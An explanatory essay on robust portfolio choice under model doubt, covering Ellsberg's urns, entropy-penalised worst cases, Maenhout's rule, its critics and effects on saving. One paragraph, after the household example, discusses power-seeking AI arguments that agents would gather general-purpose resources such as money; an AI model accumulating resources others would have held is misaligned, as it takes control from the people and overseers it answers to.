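# Robust portfolio choice and the demand for safe, liquid reserves

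## What a robust investor fears, and three ways to hold more reserves

In financial economics, robust portfolio choice is the study of how people invest when they have a probability model of the economy but suspect that it is wrong. The standard theory needs two inputs, the investor's attitude to risk and a probabilistic description of the market (Obłój and Wiesel, 2021, *Distributionally Robust Portfolio Maximisation and Marginal Utility Pricing*). A robust investor has both but does not fully trust the description, which economists then call a reference model. The aim is a portfolio that still does tolerably well if the truth is close to the reference model but does not match it exactly.

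In the best-known models, this kind of distrust leads investors to move wealth from shares and other risky assets into a safe asset, and often to spend less too. To an outside observer, their reserves appear to grow with their doubt. Whether this is cautious hedging or stockpiling depends on where the extra reserves come from.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, which draws on a paper of the same title by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, separates three kinds of uncertainty. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities, as with a fair coin. Ambiguity means having several probability models and not knowing how much weight each deserves. Misspecification means that a model's probabilities may be wrong in ways that nobody can spell out in advance and that the available data cannot rule out.

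*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the classic illustration. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all of them red or black. The player knows that one urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, but doesn't know the mix in the other. The player picks an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if the ball drawn is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the 50-50 urn whether the bet was on red or on black. No single probability justifies both choices, because preferring that urn for red implies that red has less than an even chance in the other urn, preferring it for black implies the same of black, and the two chances must add up to one.

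Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown probabilities that goes beyond the dislike of risk with known probabilities. A minority preferred the secret urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable than the rest. He described the cautious majority as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they did not actually expect the worst.

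The urn becomes a case of misspecification if the player also suspects the person drawing the balls of cheating. A player who worries only about ambiguity can list every possible mix of red and black, but that list does not cover cheating. For an investor, ambiguity might mean not knowing which of two bell curves describes yearly share returns, one centred on 3% and the other on 7%. Misspecification would be the fear that returns follow neither curve, or that their average changes over time in a way no one has modelled.

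Obłój and Wiesel grant that the border between the two worries can look artificial, since a long enough list of models turns the second into the first. The worries still differ in practice. In the investment problem in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the investor gradually learns which of the listed models fits, but the chapter assumes that the unlisted errors cannot be learned. The investor would therefore have no obvious reason to reduce reserves held against the second worry as they gain experience.

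### Planning against an imagined opponent

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave the Ellsberg pattern a decision rule. Let u stand for utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. The person keeps a set of probability models, works out the expected utility of a plan under each one, and judges the plan by the lowest figure:

value of a plan = minimum, over all models Q in the set, of E_Q[u]

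The best plan is the one with the highest minimum, hence the name max-min. Suppose a player thinks the secret urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, and utility equals money. A bet on red from that urn is worth at least 40. A bet on black is also worth at least 40, with the worst case being 60 red balls. Either bet is worth 50 with the known urn, so the player prefers that urn for both bets without contradiction.

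This is an example of robust choice, which means choosing the plan that does best when an imagined opponent picks a damaging model close to the reference model. The result depends on which models count as close. If the player admits every mix from 0 to 100 red balls, a bet on the secret urn becomes worthless. Obłój and Wiesel note that Gilboa and Schmeidler gave no specific guidance on choosing the set of models. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns that focusing only on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal times.

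Hansen and Sargent's solution is to replace the hard border with a price. The opponent may pick any model at all, but pays more the further it strays from the reference model. Their yardstick is relative entropy, a measure of how hard it is to tell two probability models apart from data. For a candidate model p and a reference model q it is

R(p, q) = E_p[log(p/q)]

which is the average evidence, in logarithms, that one observation gives in favour of p when p is true. It is zero when the models agree, and small when only a very long record could separate them. The entropy penalty, λ, is the cost charged to the opponent per unit of relative entropy, so the value of a plan becomes

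value = minimum over p of { E_p[u] + λ R(p, q) }

The opponent chooses a model to minimize this total, and the penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model. A small λ means a light penalty for distortion and represents strong doubt about the reference model. As λ grows without limit, the opponent stays at the reference model and the problem reduces to ordinary expected utility.

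The minimum has an exact solution. Setting the derivative with respect to each outcome's probability to zero gives u + λ log(p/q) = constant. The worst-case probability of an outcome is therefore its reference probability multiplied by exp(−u/λ), with everything rescaled to add up to one. Good outcomes shrink and bad ones swell, a distortion that goes by the name of exponential tilting. Putting the tilted probabilities back into the total leaves

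value = −λ log E[exp(−u/λ)]

with the expectation taken under the reference model.

*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rules. It considers someone who has a set of scientifically motivated models and fears that all of them are wrong. The opponent can choose a model outside the set, but incurs a penalty of λ times its relative entropy to the nearest model in the set. This criterion reduces to max-min over the listed models when λ is infinite, and to the formula above when the list has only one model. The paper's main contribution is a set of axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences, that imply a criterion of this kind and so give the penalty a foundation in the theory of choice.

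### One gamble, worked through

Suppose a gamble pays 100 or 0 with equal probability, utility equals money, and λ = 100. The factor exp(−u/λ) is exp(−1), or about 0.37, for the win and 1 for the loss. The worst-case probability of winning is then 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. The average of the two factors under the reference model is 0.684, so an investor with this much doubt values the gamble at −100 × log(0.684), or about 38, compared with 50 for someone who trusts the odds.

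The answer is 38 because a 27% chance of 100 is worth 27 and the opponent's penalty adds 11, which is the relative entropy of about 0.11 multiplied by 100. The robust investor values the gamble at more than its worst-case expected value of 27 to allow for how implausible the worst case is.

| Entropy penalty λ | Worst-case chance of winning | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 50% | 50 |
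| 1,000 | 47.5% | 49 |
| 100 | 27% | 38 |
| 50 | 12% | 28 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 14 |

Suppose the same person could instead take a certain 40. Because it pays the same in every state, tilting the probabilities doesn't change its value, which is 40 at every λ. The trusting investor takes the gamble, and the investor with λ = 100 takes the 40. This is the basic reason doubt favours safe assets.

A doubter need not give up risk altogether. Halving the stake, so that the payoff is 50 or 0, raises the worst-case chance of winning to 38% at λ = 100. The half-size gamble is worth about 22, more than half the full-size gamble's value of 38, because the opponent distorts the odds less when less is at stake. The worst case depends on the plan, so an investor can soften it by taking a smaller position.

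In a single gamble like this one, we cannot tell from choices alone whether someone distrusts the odds or just dislikes risk more. The same formula also describes someone who trusts the 50% completely but is more averse to risk, with −exp(−u/λ) in place of u.

The statistician I. J. Good held in 1952 that a worst-case plan is reasonable only if the worst case is itself believable, which limits how small λ can reasonably be. Hansen and Sargent (2017), in *Prices of Macroeconomic Uncertainties with Tenuous Beliefs*, apply this test by asking how easily data could tell the worst-case model from the others. For the gamble, relative entropy of 0.11 per draw means that ten draws typically give evidence of about 3 to 1 for the true model over its rival, which leaves room for doubt. A hundred draws give tens of thousands to one. So λ = 100 is defensible for a bet with a short record but unreasonable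 for a coin that anyone can toss hundreds of times.

*Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice* (Pathak, 2002) raises a more basic objection. To compute relative entropy, the investor must know the reference model, but someone who knows that this model is true has no reason to act on a worse one. Pathak also objects that the framework doesn't let investors learn how imprecise their instruments are. The first objection is much weaker if the reference model is a working approximation that nobody believes is true, which is how Hansen and Sargent treat it. Then the worst-case probabilities are a tool for finding robust plans rather than a forecast, much as Ellsberg's players act cautiously without expecting the worst. The objection about learning is harder to dismiss, particularly for an investor who collects data for decades.

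### Why average returns deserve the most doubt

The two main numbers in a model of the stock market are the average return and the volatility, which is the typical size of the swings around that average. One is harder to learn than the other.

When returns are measured in logarithms, the average yearly return estimated from 25 years of data is the change in the log price from the first day to the last, divided by 25. The prices in between cancel out, so checking them every day, or even every second, does not improve the estimate. If yearly volatility is σ, the standard error of the estimate after T years is σ/√T. With a volatility of 16% and 25 years of data, that is 3.2 percentage points, so a measured average of 6% is compatible with a true average anywhere from roughly zero to 12%. Even with a century of data, the standard error is 1.6 points.

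Volatility is easier to estimate than expected return because every daily return carries information about it. With N observations, the standard error is about σ/√(2N). For a volatility of 16%, that is about 0.7 percentage points after one year of 250 trading days and about 0.14 after 25 years. These figures assume independent returns and constant volatility. Real markets satisfy neither assumption exactly, but the difference in precision is large enough to remain under some departure from them.

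This contrast is most extreme in robust models set in continuous time. An investor who watches prices without interruption could detect a false volatility at once, so the opponent gains nothing by proposing one. In Pathak's formal version, the same events must be impossible under the alternative models and the reference model, so the alternatives can differ from the reference only in the drift, the average direction of movement. The relative entropy per year is half the square of the ratio of the change in drift to volatility. If the opponent lowers the average return by 2 points, again with volatility at 16%, relative entropy is about 0.008 a year, or 0.2 over 25 years. Twenty-five years of prices would therefore provide evidence of only about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the right model.

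Lowering the average return by two percentage points costs an investor a great deal of money over a working life and removes much of the reason to own shares. Doubt therefore reduces the reward the investor counts on for taking risk, but doesn't change the measured risk.

It is less clear how far this generalises. Obłój and Wiesel let the opponent make any small change to the distribution of returns, including its volatility. They find that the cut in the risky position does not consistently rise or fall with the Sharpe ratio (the extra average return per unit of volatility), and that the mix of risky assets can also change. Doubt may not change behaviour at all. In a forecasting problem in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, with a bell-curve reference model and a penalty on squared errors, the robust forecaster announces the same number as the trusting one but expects to do worse.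 So any link between doubt and reserves depends on the details of each case.

### Safe, liquid, and three sources of reserves

The word "reserves" covers two properties, safety and liquidity, that often go together but do not have to. An asset is safe if its future value is not in doubt, and liquid if its owner can spend it or sell it at once without loss. Shares in a large company are liquid but not safe. A five-year deposit at a sound bank, with a large penalty for early withdrawal, is safe in money terms but not liquid. Cash is both, as long as prices are stable. The gamble above explains only a preference for safety, because it has a single payoff date and so the ability to sell early has no value. Liquidity matters to someone who may need money before an investment pays out, and who is unsure when that need will arise or what the investment would sell for at that point.

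Consider a household with 60 in shares, 40 in bank deposits and an income of 10 that it plans to spend. It grows more doubtful and wants larger deposits, which it can get in three ways. The first is to change the composition of its wealth by selling 20 of its shares and banking the proceeds. Deposits rise to 60, total wealth stays at 100 and spending does not change, while someone else now carries the risk of those shares. The second is to save by cutting its own consumption. If it spends 6 of its income instead of 10, deposits rise to 44 and total wealth to 104. The third is acquisition, which means taking control of resources that others would have held. The household might draw 20 from a shared credit line before the other members can, or use its influence to secure a payment that would otherwise have gone to a neighbour.

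Deposits are 60 after either the sale of shares or the raid on the credit line, so one cannot tell from the balance alone which took place. Whenever an investor, saver, bank or machine holds more reserves because it is in doubt, one has to ask whether it swapped one asset for another, whether it spent less, and whether anyone else ended up with less control over resources.

According to arguments about power-seeking AI, agents with very different goals would all gather general-purpose resources, of which money is the clearest example. Doubt about its own model would give such an agent another reason to accumulate if the agent responds by acquiring more. If it responds only by moving to safer holdings or spending less, it can be very cautious without taking anything from anyone.

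## Maenhout's investor: how doubt about returns moves wealth into the safe asset

Robert Merton solved the standard problem of lifetime investment in 1969 for an investor who knows the average return on shares. Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, let that investor doubt the average and derived a one-line rule in which doubt moves wealth from shares into a safe asset. The rule is simple because of a step that other economists have disputed. It also covers only one risky asset, and an investor with several to choose from may not move into cash at all.

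### Merton's rule

Merton's investor can hold two assets. One pays a riskless rate r, and the other, such as a broad fund of shares, has a constant average return μ and a constant volatility σ. Past returns carry no information about future ones. The investor can trade at any moment without cost, and chooses how much to spend and what fraction α of wealth to keep in shares. Relative risk aversion γ is constant, so the investor dislikes a gamble over a tenth of their wealth equally whether they are rich or poor.

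Under these assumptions the choice of α separates from the choice of spending. The best α is the one that maximises

α(μ − r) − ½γα²σ²

The first term is the extra average return from holding shares. The second is a charge for risk, which grows with the square of the position because the variance of wealth does. Setting the derivative to zero gives μ − r = γασ², and therefore

risky share = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

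Suppose r is 2%, shares earn an average premium μ − r of 6%, volatility is 16% and γ is 5. The investor then puts 0.06/(5 × 0.0256), or 47%, of wealth in shares and the other 53% in the safe asset. These percentages don't depend on wealth or age, so someone with 100 million keeps 53 million in the safe asset, whether they are 30 or 60.

The estimate of μ is the weak point, because even with 25 years of returns, an investor who measures a premium of 6% cannot rule out a true premium of 3%. If the true premium were 3%, the right fraction of wealth to hold in shares would be 23%. An investor who held 47% would do no better than one who held no shares, because the risk would offset the reward and the two terms above would cancel exactly.

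### The opponent's move

In Maenhout's version, an imagined opponent can change the average return on shares from μ to μ + σg, where g is a negative number. Volatility, which the investor can measure well, stays as it was. The shift has a relative entropy of ½g² per year, and the opponent pays 1/θ for each unit. The investor now faces

α(μ − r + σg) − ½γα²σ² + g²/(2θ)

The opponent picks g to make this as small as possible. The derivative with respect to g is ασ + g/θ, which is zero when

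g = −θασ

The worst-case average return is therefore μ − θασ². The cut, θασ², is larger when doubt is stronger, when shares are more volatile and when the investor holds more of them, and it is zero for an investor who holds no shares.

Putting this g back into the expression, the opponent takes θα²σ² off the expected return and pays half of that in penalty. The investor is left with

α(μ − r) − ½(γ + θ)α²σ²

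which is Merton's problem with γ + θ in place of γ. Maenhout's rule follows at once:

risky share = (μ − r)/((γ + θ)σ²)

If θ = 5 in the example and the investor kept 47% in shares, the opponent would cut the average return by 5 × 0.47 × 0.0256, or 6 points, which is the whole premium. Selling half the shares halves the cut to 3 points. The investor ends up with 23% in shares and 77% in the safe asset, the same split a trusting investor would choose if they believed the premium was 3%.

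| Doubt θ | Worst-case premium | In shares | In the safe asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 39% | 61% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 3% | 23% | 77% |
| 10 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 9% | 91% |

An investor with wealth of 100 whose θ rises from 0 to 5 sells shares worth about 23 and puts the proceeds in the safe asset. Their reserves grow by that amount, while their total wealth stays at 100.

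The swap works like insurance, and Merton's original expression gives its cost. If the premium really is 6%, the trusting investor's portfolio is worth as much as a guaranteed 1.4% a year above the riskless rate, and the doubter's about 1.05%, so doubt costs 0.35 points a year. If the premium is 3%, the doubter comes out ahead by the same 0.35 points, and if it is zero, by a little over one point.

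An investor who doubts the returns on shares can sell them to someone else. When all investors have the same doubt, it affects mostly prices and changes holdings much less, because somebody has to own the shares. Their price must fall until the average return is high enough to keep people holding them. Maenhout calculated that reasonable parameters produce an equity premium of 4% to 6% this way, along with a lower riskless rate.

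### The disputed step

The price 1/θ looks harmless, but it is not the price that Hansen and Sargent's opponent pays. In their framework the entropy penalty λ is a fixed number in units of utility. How much damage the opponent can do is also a matter of utility, and that depends on how rich the investor is. Write V for the value function, the highest expected lifetime utility that an investor with wealth W can reach, and V_W for its slope. Pathak derives the worst-case shift for a fixed penalty as

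g = −ασ × (W V_W/λ)

The term in brackets has taken the place of θ. W V_W is the utility at stake in a proportional change of wealth, and for a γ of 5 it falls with roughly the fourth power of wealth. An investor with an effective θ of 5 would act, after a doubling of wealth, as if θ were about 0.3. After a halving it would be about 80. (These figures assume that V keeps the shape it has in Merton's problem, which is only approximately true.)

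A fixed penalty therefore gives no simple portfolio rule. The share in risky assets depends on wealth, the value function depends on the shares the investor will choose at every future level of wealth, and the equation linking them has no known general solution. Logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, is an exception because W V_W is then constant.

The behaviour is odd as well as awkward to compute. Getting richer gives an investor no new evidence about share returns, so it's hard to see why it should almost cure their doubts. Maenhout removed the problem by letting the penalty move with the value function:

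λ = (1 − γ)V/θ

In this setting (1 − γ)V equals W V_W, so the bracket in the formula for g is always θ. Wealth therefore drops out, and rich and poor doubters now hold the same mix of assets. The penalty stays positive when γ is above 1 because V is then negative.

Pathak, writing in 2002 about an earlier draft, objected that this breaks the link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's max-min rule, which needs a set of models to minimise over. Hansen, Sargent and their co-authors supply that set by placing a lifetime limit on the opponent's relative entropy, and they interpret λ as the penalty on entropy at which the opponent would choose to use exactly that limit. Even with a fixed λ, the link is only partial, because the limit and the penalty lead to the same best plan but can rank other plans differently. Pathak pointed out that the theorem establishing the shared best plan assumes a constant λ. If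 λ varies with V, he argued, the theorem doesn't apply, and Maenhout's investor has no stated set of models to be cautious about.

His second complaint was about timing. A lifetime budget lets the opponent save its entropy for the moments when a distortion would hurt most. With Maenhout's scaling, the opponent makes the same cut every day, which defeats the purpose of a lifetime budget.

Pathak preferred to limit the opponent at each moment separately, with the bound ½g² ≤ τ. The opponent always goes to the limit, so g = −√(2τ), and the rule becomes

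risky share = (μ − r − σ√(2τ))/(γσ²)

Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein had already solved this problem in 2002, and Epstein and Martin Schneider had provided axioms for the preferences behind it. This rule doesn't depend on wealth either, and it needs no scaling.

The two rules can agree at one point and differ everywhere else. Choose τ so that the bound takes 3 points off the average return. At a premium of 6%, this investor and a Maenhout investor with θ = 5 both hold 23% in shares. Now let the premium on offer change:

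| Premium in the reference model | Full trust | Maenhout's rule, θ = 5 | Fixed cut of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| 4% | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| 6% | 47% | 23% | 23% |
| 9% | 70% | 35% | 47% |

Under the fixed bound, even a tiny holding is subject to the full 3-point cut in expected return, so in some markets the investor wants no shares at all. Selling short doesn't help, because a short seller's worst case is a return higher than expected. In Maenhout's model, the cut shrinks with the holding, so the investor always keeps some shares. The fixed bound can therefore account for the many households that own no shares, including some wealthy ones, while Maenhout's rule can't.

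Costis Skiadas defended the scaling in a 2002 argument that Pathak reports. The argument rests on recursive utility, in which a person values a plan by combining current spending with the value of the future, and can make a separate allowance for how uncertain that future value is. Skiadas showed that Hansen and Sargent's criterion belongs to this family. Once the opponent has moved, the criterion reduces future value by a penalty equal to its variance divided by 2λ. Maenhout's scaling makes this penalty inversely proportional to value itself. Mark Schroder and Skiadas had studied that form in 1999, and Skiadas regarded it as a natural generalisation. So the preferences exist and are coherent. Pathak accepted this but thought it beside the point, because the same formula describes someone who has no doubts and merely dislikes variable prospects.

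Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) partly settle the matter in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*. They start from limits on entropy instead of a penalty, and set the limits so that the level of wealth makes no difference. Maenhout's scaling is then a special case, which gives it the kind of foundation that Pathak found missing. But they also show that the scaling covers only ambiguity. The investor considers different average returns but never questions that the average is constant and that returns are independent over time. Maenhout's investor therefore fears having the wrong average return, but not misspecification in the strict sense.

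### Doubt that looks like dislike of risk

Since θ enters the rule only through the sum γ + θ, share holdings alone cannot distinguish θ from γ. An investor with γ = 10 and no doubts holds 23% in shares, and so does one with γ = 5 and θ = 5. Maenhout shows that his investor is indistinguishable from one with recursive preferences and no doubts. In Pathak's account, that investor has risk aversion of γ + θ and a willingness to shift spending over time of 1/γ, so doubt changes the attitude to risk but not to timing, which matters for saving. Pathak adds that a pessimist with γ = 5 and no doubts who expects a premium of 3% would also have the same holdings.

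The two investors behave differently when the gamble changes, because a person's risk aversion applies to every gamble but doubt applies only to a particular model. On a coin toss with known odds, the doubter acts on a γ of 5 and the trusting investor on a γ of 10. Maenhout describes "effective" risk aversion as specific to the environment. Ellsberg's two urns test for this difference by offering a gamble with known odds alongside one with unknown odds. Markets seldom offer that comparison, and Pathak wondered whether anyone could separate risk from uncertainty in market data.

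The distinction between doubt and risk aversion still matters for predicting reserves. Convincing evidence that the premium is 6% should lead the doubting investor to buy more shares, and the portion of their wealth in the safe asset would fall from 77% towards 53%. The investor with γ = 10, who already trusts the 6% estimate, would not change their portfolio.

### How much doubt the data allow

Because θ is a free parameter, a theorist can fit almost any portfolio by adjusting it. Economists in this field usually limit its value with detection-error probabilities. Suppose a statistician receives T years of returns, equally likely to come from the reference model or the investor's worst case, and picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is how often the statistician picks the wrong model. A probability of 50% means the data don't help tell the models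 apart, and one near zero means the statistician would almost always identify the right one.

For a constant shift g the calculation is short. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio has a normal distribution with mean ½g²T and variance g²T, which follows from the formulas in Pathak's appendix. The statistician errs when it comes out with the wrong sign, so

error probability = Φ(−½|g|√T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under Maenhout's rule |g| is θ/(γ + θ) times the Sharpe ratio (μ − r)/σ, here 0.375. The example then gives:

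| Doubt θ | Error probability, 25 years of data | Error probability, 100 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 38% |
| 5 | 32% | 17% |
| 10 | 27% | 11% |
| 20 | 23% | 7% |
| No limit | 17% | 3% |

In the 25-year column, the statistician is wrong 17% of the time even under unlimited doubt, because the worst-case premium never falls below zero and 25 years of returns cannot reliably distinguish a premium of 6% from none. If we call a worst case believable when the error probability is at least 10%, then 25 years of data rule out no value of θ. A century of data limits θ to about 11, which corresponds to a safe share of 85%. The 10% cut-off is a convention, and the calculation assumes a constant premium over the century, but it still allows a safe share anywhere from 53% to 85%.

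Maenhout's later article, *Robust Portfolio Rules and Detection-Error Probabilities for a Mean-Reverting Risk Premium*, studies an investor whose reference model has a premium that drifts away from its long-run level and returns to it. Doubt still lowers the total holding of shares, but by less than when returns are independent over time, because of how well data can distinguish the reference model from the alternative. More of the remaining holding hedges against changes in future investment opportunities.

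Shen (2015), in *How much should life-cycle investors adapt their behavior when confronted with model uncertainty?*, uses a confidence region instead. The worst case has to lie within the ordinary statistical margin of error around her estimates, which come from monthly US data for 1961 to 2013. Her investors doubt expected inflation and the growth of their own income, but trust the model of share returns itself. The method allows values of θ up to about 6 for a person with no labour income, but only barely above 1 for a young worker whose future earnings are worth a hundred times their savings, because the worker's doubts about income apply to a far larger sum. No single value of θ is therefore reasonable for every problem.

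### The fear that bad years come in runs

Maenhout's investor keeps a constant 23% of wealth in shares, so when share prices fall, the investor has to buy more to get back to that percentage. A person with a general distrust of the model might well sell instead.

Balter and colleagues explain why. In their simplest example, returns are either high or low in each of two periods, with the same probabilities both times. An investor who worries only about ambiguity considers other probabilities of a high return but assumes the same one applies in both periods. An investor who worries about misspecification lets the second-period probability depend on what happened in the first. The opponent has a single entropy budget for both periods and can use it wherever it harms the investor most.

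The worst case depends on γ. If bad years tended to come before good ones, better prospects would partly make up for a loss, and a long-term investor with γ above 1 would value shares for that protection. In this investor's worst case, low returns instead lead to lower expected returns, and high returns to higher ones. An investor with γ below 1 would rather speculate on such patterns than hedge, and fears that low returns will lead to higher expected returns and high returns to lower ones. An investor with logarithmic utility doesn't care about either pattern and faces only ordinary ambiguity about the average return.

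Most estimates and textbook examples put γ above 1, so the fear of runs is the more relevant of the two. It makes the safe share depend on past returns. After a string of losses the investor grows more pessimistic, and one who is impatient enough may leave the stock market altogether. Balter and colleagues connect this with Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel's (2011) finding that people who have lived through poor returns take less financial risk. The usual explanation is that people learn from their own experience, but in this model nobody learns, and the same behaviour comes from a fixed distrust that weighs more heavily after losses. Such an investor would add to reserves just when markets fall, though still by selling shares to somebody else.

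### Several risky assets and unequal doubts

With more than one risky asset, the effect of doubt depends on whether the investor doubts them all equally. Suppose the opponent can shift the mean of each underlying source of risk separately, with the same penalty applying to each, under Maenhout's scaling. All risky holdings then shrink by the same factor, γ/(γ + θ), so their proportions don't change. Doubt still acts like extra risk aversion, and all the wealth that leaves the risky assets goes into the safe one.

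According to Pathak, Raman Uppal and Tan Wang's 2003 paper on underdiversification extended Maenhout's model to many assets and let the strength of doubt differ between groups of them. They used the model to explain why investors hold so few different shares, and in particular why they hold so many from their own country, a pattern economists call home bias.

Suppose an investor can hold a home share fund and a foreign share fund, each with a premium of 6% and a volatility of 16%. Their correlation is 0.5, and γ is again 5. A trusting investor holds 31% in each fund and 38% in the safe asset. If doubt takes 2 points off the foreign premium and nothing off the home premium, foreign shares fall to 10% of wealth, home shares rise to 42%, and the safe asset rises to 48%. Half of the money that leaves foreign shares moves into home shares, because the two funds are partial substitutes. If doubt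 takes 3 points off the foreign premium, the investor holds no foreign shares and has 47% in home shares.

So wealth moves towards whatever the investor doubts least, which need not be cash or even a safe asset. Pathak asks whether anyone would advise an employee to fill a retirement account with shares in their own company. An employee may feel they know their employer better than any other firm, and the model's optimal portfolio would then favour those shares. But if the company fails, the employee loses both job and savings. Familiarity reduces doubt about the average return, but not this risk.

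More surprisingly, Vardas and Xepapadeas find in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings* that doubt can raise the total share of wealth in risky assets, even when the investor is equally worried about all of them. With two risky assets, doubt lowers both holdings if the correlation between the assets is below about 0.71. Above that level, doubt never raises both holdings, but it can raise one by more than it lowers the other.

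Suppose a calm asset has a volatility of 10% and a premium of 3%, a wild one has a volatility of 25% and a premium of 7.5%, and their correlation is 0.9. With γ = 5, a trusting investor holds 31.6% in the calm asset and 12.6% in the wild one, or 44.2% in total. Under Vardas and Xepapadeas's kind of opponent, with Maenhout's scaling and θ = 2, the holdings become 42.8% and 3.0%, or 45.8% in total. The investor now holds less in the safe asset but also takes less risk. Portfolio volatility falls from 6.2% to 5.0% because it takes two and a half times as much money in the calm asset to carry the same risk as in the wild one.

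The doubt is also not quite equal across the two assets, because Vardas and Xepapadeas let the opponent apply one common shift to two underlying shocks. The first asset depends on only one of these shocks and the second on both, so in the example the second loses about a third more premium per unit of volatility. If the opponent could shift each shock separately under the same penalty, both holdings would shrink in proportion, so the surprising result comes from unequal doubt. When Vardas and Xepapadeas explicitly give the two assets different levels of doubt, they find that the investor may buy more of the asset the investor trusts more. This version of home bias uses a fixed penalty, so it does not depend on the disputed scaling.

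### When cash is not the refuge

In Merton's problem, the safe asset is safe by assumption. Actual cash loses value when prices rise, so an investor who distrusts inflation forecasts has reason to distrust cash too. In Shen's model, investors choose among cash, ten-year government bonds and shares. She reports that doubt about inflation "dramatically increases" the demand for long-term bonds when inflation is low.

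Her tables don't support the adverb. A 30-year-old investor with no labour income, γ = 5 and state variables at their long-run averages holds 124.51% of wealth in ten-year bonds and 14.79% in shares, borrowing to pay for the excess. When θ rises from 0 to 4, bonds rise to 124.71% and shares fall to 14.35%. The changes are small because the worst case is mild, with inflation only about 0.05 percentage points higher than in the reference model and the average return on shares lower by about as much. The response is larger with labour income. At age 30 and with θ = 1, shares fall from 103% to 88% of financial wealth, but bonds rise by only 1.5 percentage points because nearly all the money from the shares goes to reduce borrowing.

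The direction of the move into bonds still makes sense, for a reason specific to the model. The inflation shock that Shen's investor doubts affects share returns but not the nominal return on ten-year bonds, and it erodes the purchasing power of cash and bonds alike. Long bonds gain a little because the investor fully trusts the model of their returns.

Bonds are less appealing to investors without that trust. Horváth (2017), in *Essays on robust asset pricing*, studies investors who are unsure about a market with changing interest rates. They want extra return for holding long-term bonds, the same kind of asset that Shen's investors treat as a refuge. Long-term bonds have historically earned more than seems reasonable for their risk. Horváth's model can explain this with a relative risk aversion below 4, but it would need implausibly risk-averse investors if they had no doubts about the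 market.

Which assets are safe also depends on what the investor owes. Another of Horváth's essays concerns a pension fund, which cares about its assets relative to the pensions it has promised. Doubt leads the fund to match its liabilities much more closely, whatever its manager's attitude to risk. Promised pensions behave like long-term debt, so their present value rises sharply when interest rates fall. If the fund held only cash, its balance would be steady, but its ability to cover those pensions would vary widely with interest rates. The cautious choice is therefore to hold assets whose value rises and falls with that of the pensions.

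Maenhout's investor can sell shares at any moment without cost, so the safe asset is no easier to sell, and none of these moves is a search for liquidity. Horváth models an investor who is uncertain about future trading costs. This uncertainty adds between 0.05% and 0.10% to the return that investors require from an asset for the first 1% of trading cost. The effect is modest, but it reflects a demand for assets that are easy to sell, which doubt about average returns alone does not produce.

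## Maenhout's investor over time: spending, saving and the growth of wealth

When Maenhout's investor starts to doubt the return on shares, they move part of their wealth from shares into the safe asset, and total wealth stays at 100. Its later growth depends on how much the investor spends each year and what the rest earns. Most investors of this type save more when they have such doubts. But if the reference model is right, the extra saving never makes up for the returns they give up, so on average they end up poorer than an investor who trusts the model.

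### The spending rule

Once the investor and the imagined opponent have both made their best moves, the portfolio is worth as much to the investor as an account that pays a guaranteed rate

R = r + S²/(2(γ + θ))

S is the Sharpe ratio, (μ − r)/σ. The formula comes from substituting Maenhout's risky share into the expression the investor maximises. In the running example S is 0.375, so R is 3.4% for a trusting investor and 2.7% for a doubter with θ = 5.

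Maenhout's scaling keeps the portfolio problem the same at every level of wealth, so the investor can plan spending as if all their money sat in this account. Let δ stand for impatience, the yearly rate at which the investor discounts future satisfaction. The best plan for someone with a guaranteed return is to let spending grow at the rate (R − δ)/γ. Wealth grows at R minus the fraction spent. An investor with no final date spends a constant fraction of wealth, so the two growth rates must be equal, and

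spending/wealth = δ/γ + ((γ − 1)/γ)(r + S²/(2(γ + θ)))

Pathak writes out the equations of Maenhout's problem, and solving them for an endless horizon gives the same rule.

With δ at 4%, the trusting investor spends 3.5% of wealth a year and the doubting investor spends 3.0%. If each has wealth of 100, the doubting investor therefore saves about 0.5 more a year, in addition to making a one-time shift of 23 from shares to the safe asset.

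θ appears only in the last term, which shrinks as doubt grows. If γ is above 1, that term has a positive coefficient and doubt lowers spending. If γ is below 1, the coefficient is negative and doubt raises spending. At γ = 1 the term drops out, and the investor spends δ, here 4% of wealth, however strong the doubt.

### Income and substitution effects

Doubt affects spending by lowering R, the return the investor can count on. A lower return gives the investor a reason to spend more now, because waiting earns less (the substitution effect). It also gives a reason to spend less now, because the same wealth will pay for less spending over a lifetime (the income effect). The income effect is stronger for investors who want a steady standard of living, while the substitution effect is stronger for those who don't mind postponing spending when the reward is good.

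In Merton's problem, γ controls both the dislike of risk and the wish for steady spending. A person with a high γ is therefore reluctant to move spending between years, so the income effect outweighs the substitution effect.

Values of γ below 1 are less relevant to real investors and can produce strange results. In the example, a trusting investor with γ = 0.8 would borrow to hold almost three times their wealth in shares and would spend 2.3% of wealth a year. With θ = 5, the same person would spend 4.2%. For a trusting investor with γ = 0.5, the formula gives a negative spending rate, so no best plan exists, because returns look so good that delaying spending by another year always seems better. Enough doubt removes this problem, and with θ = 5 the investor spends 4.7%.

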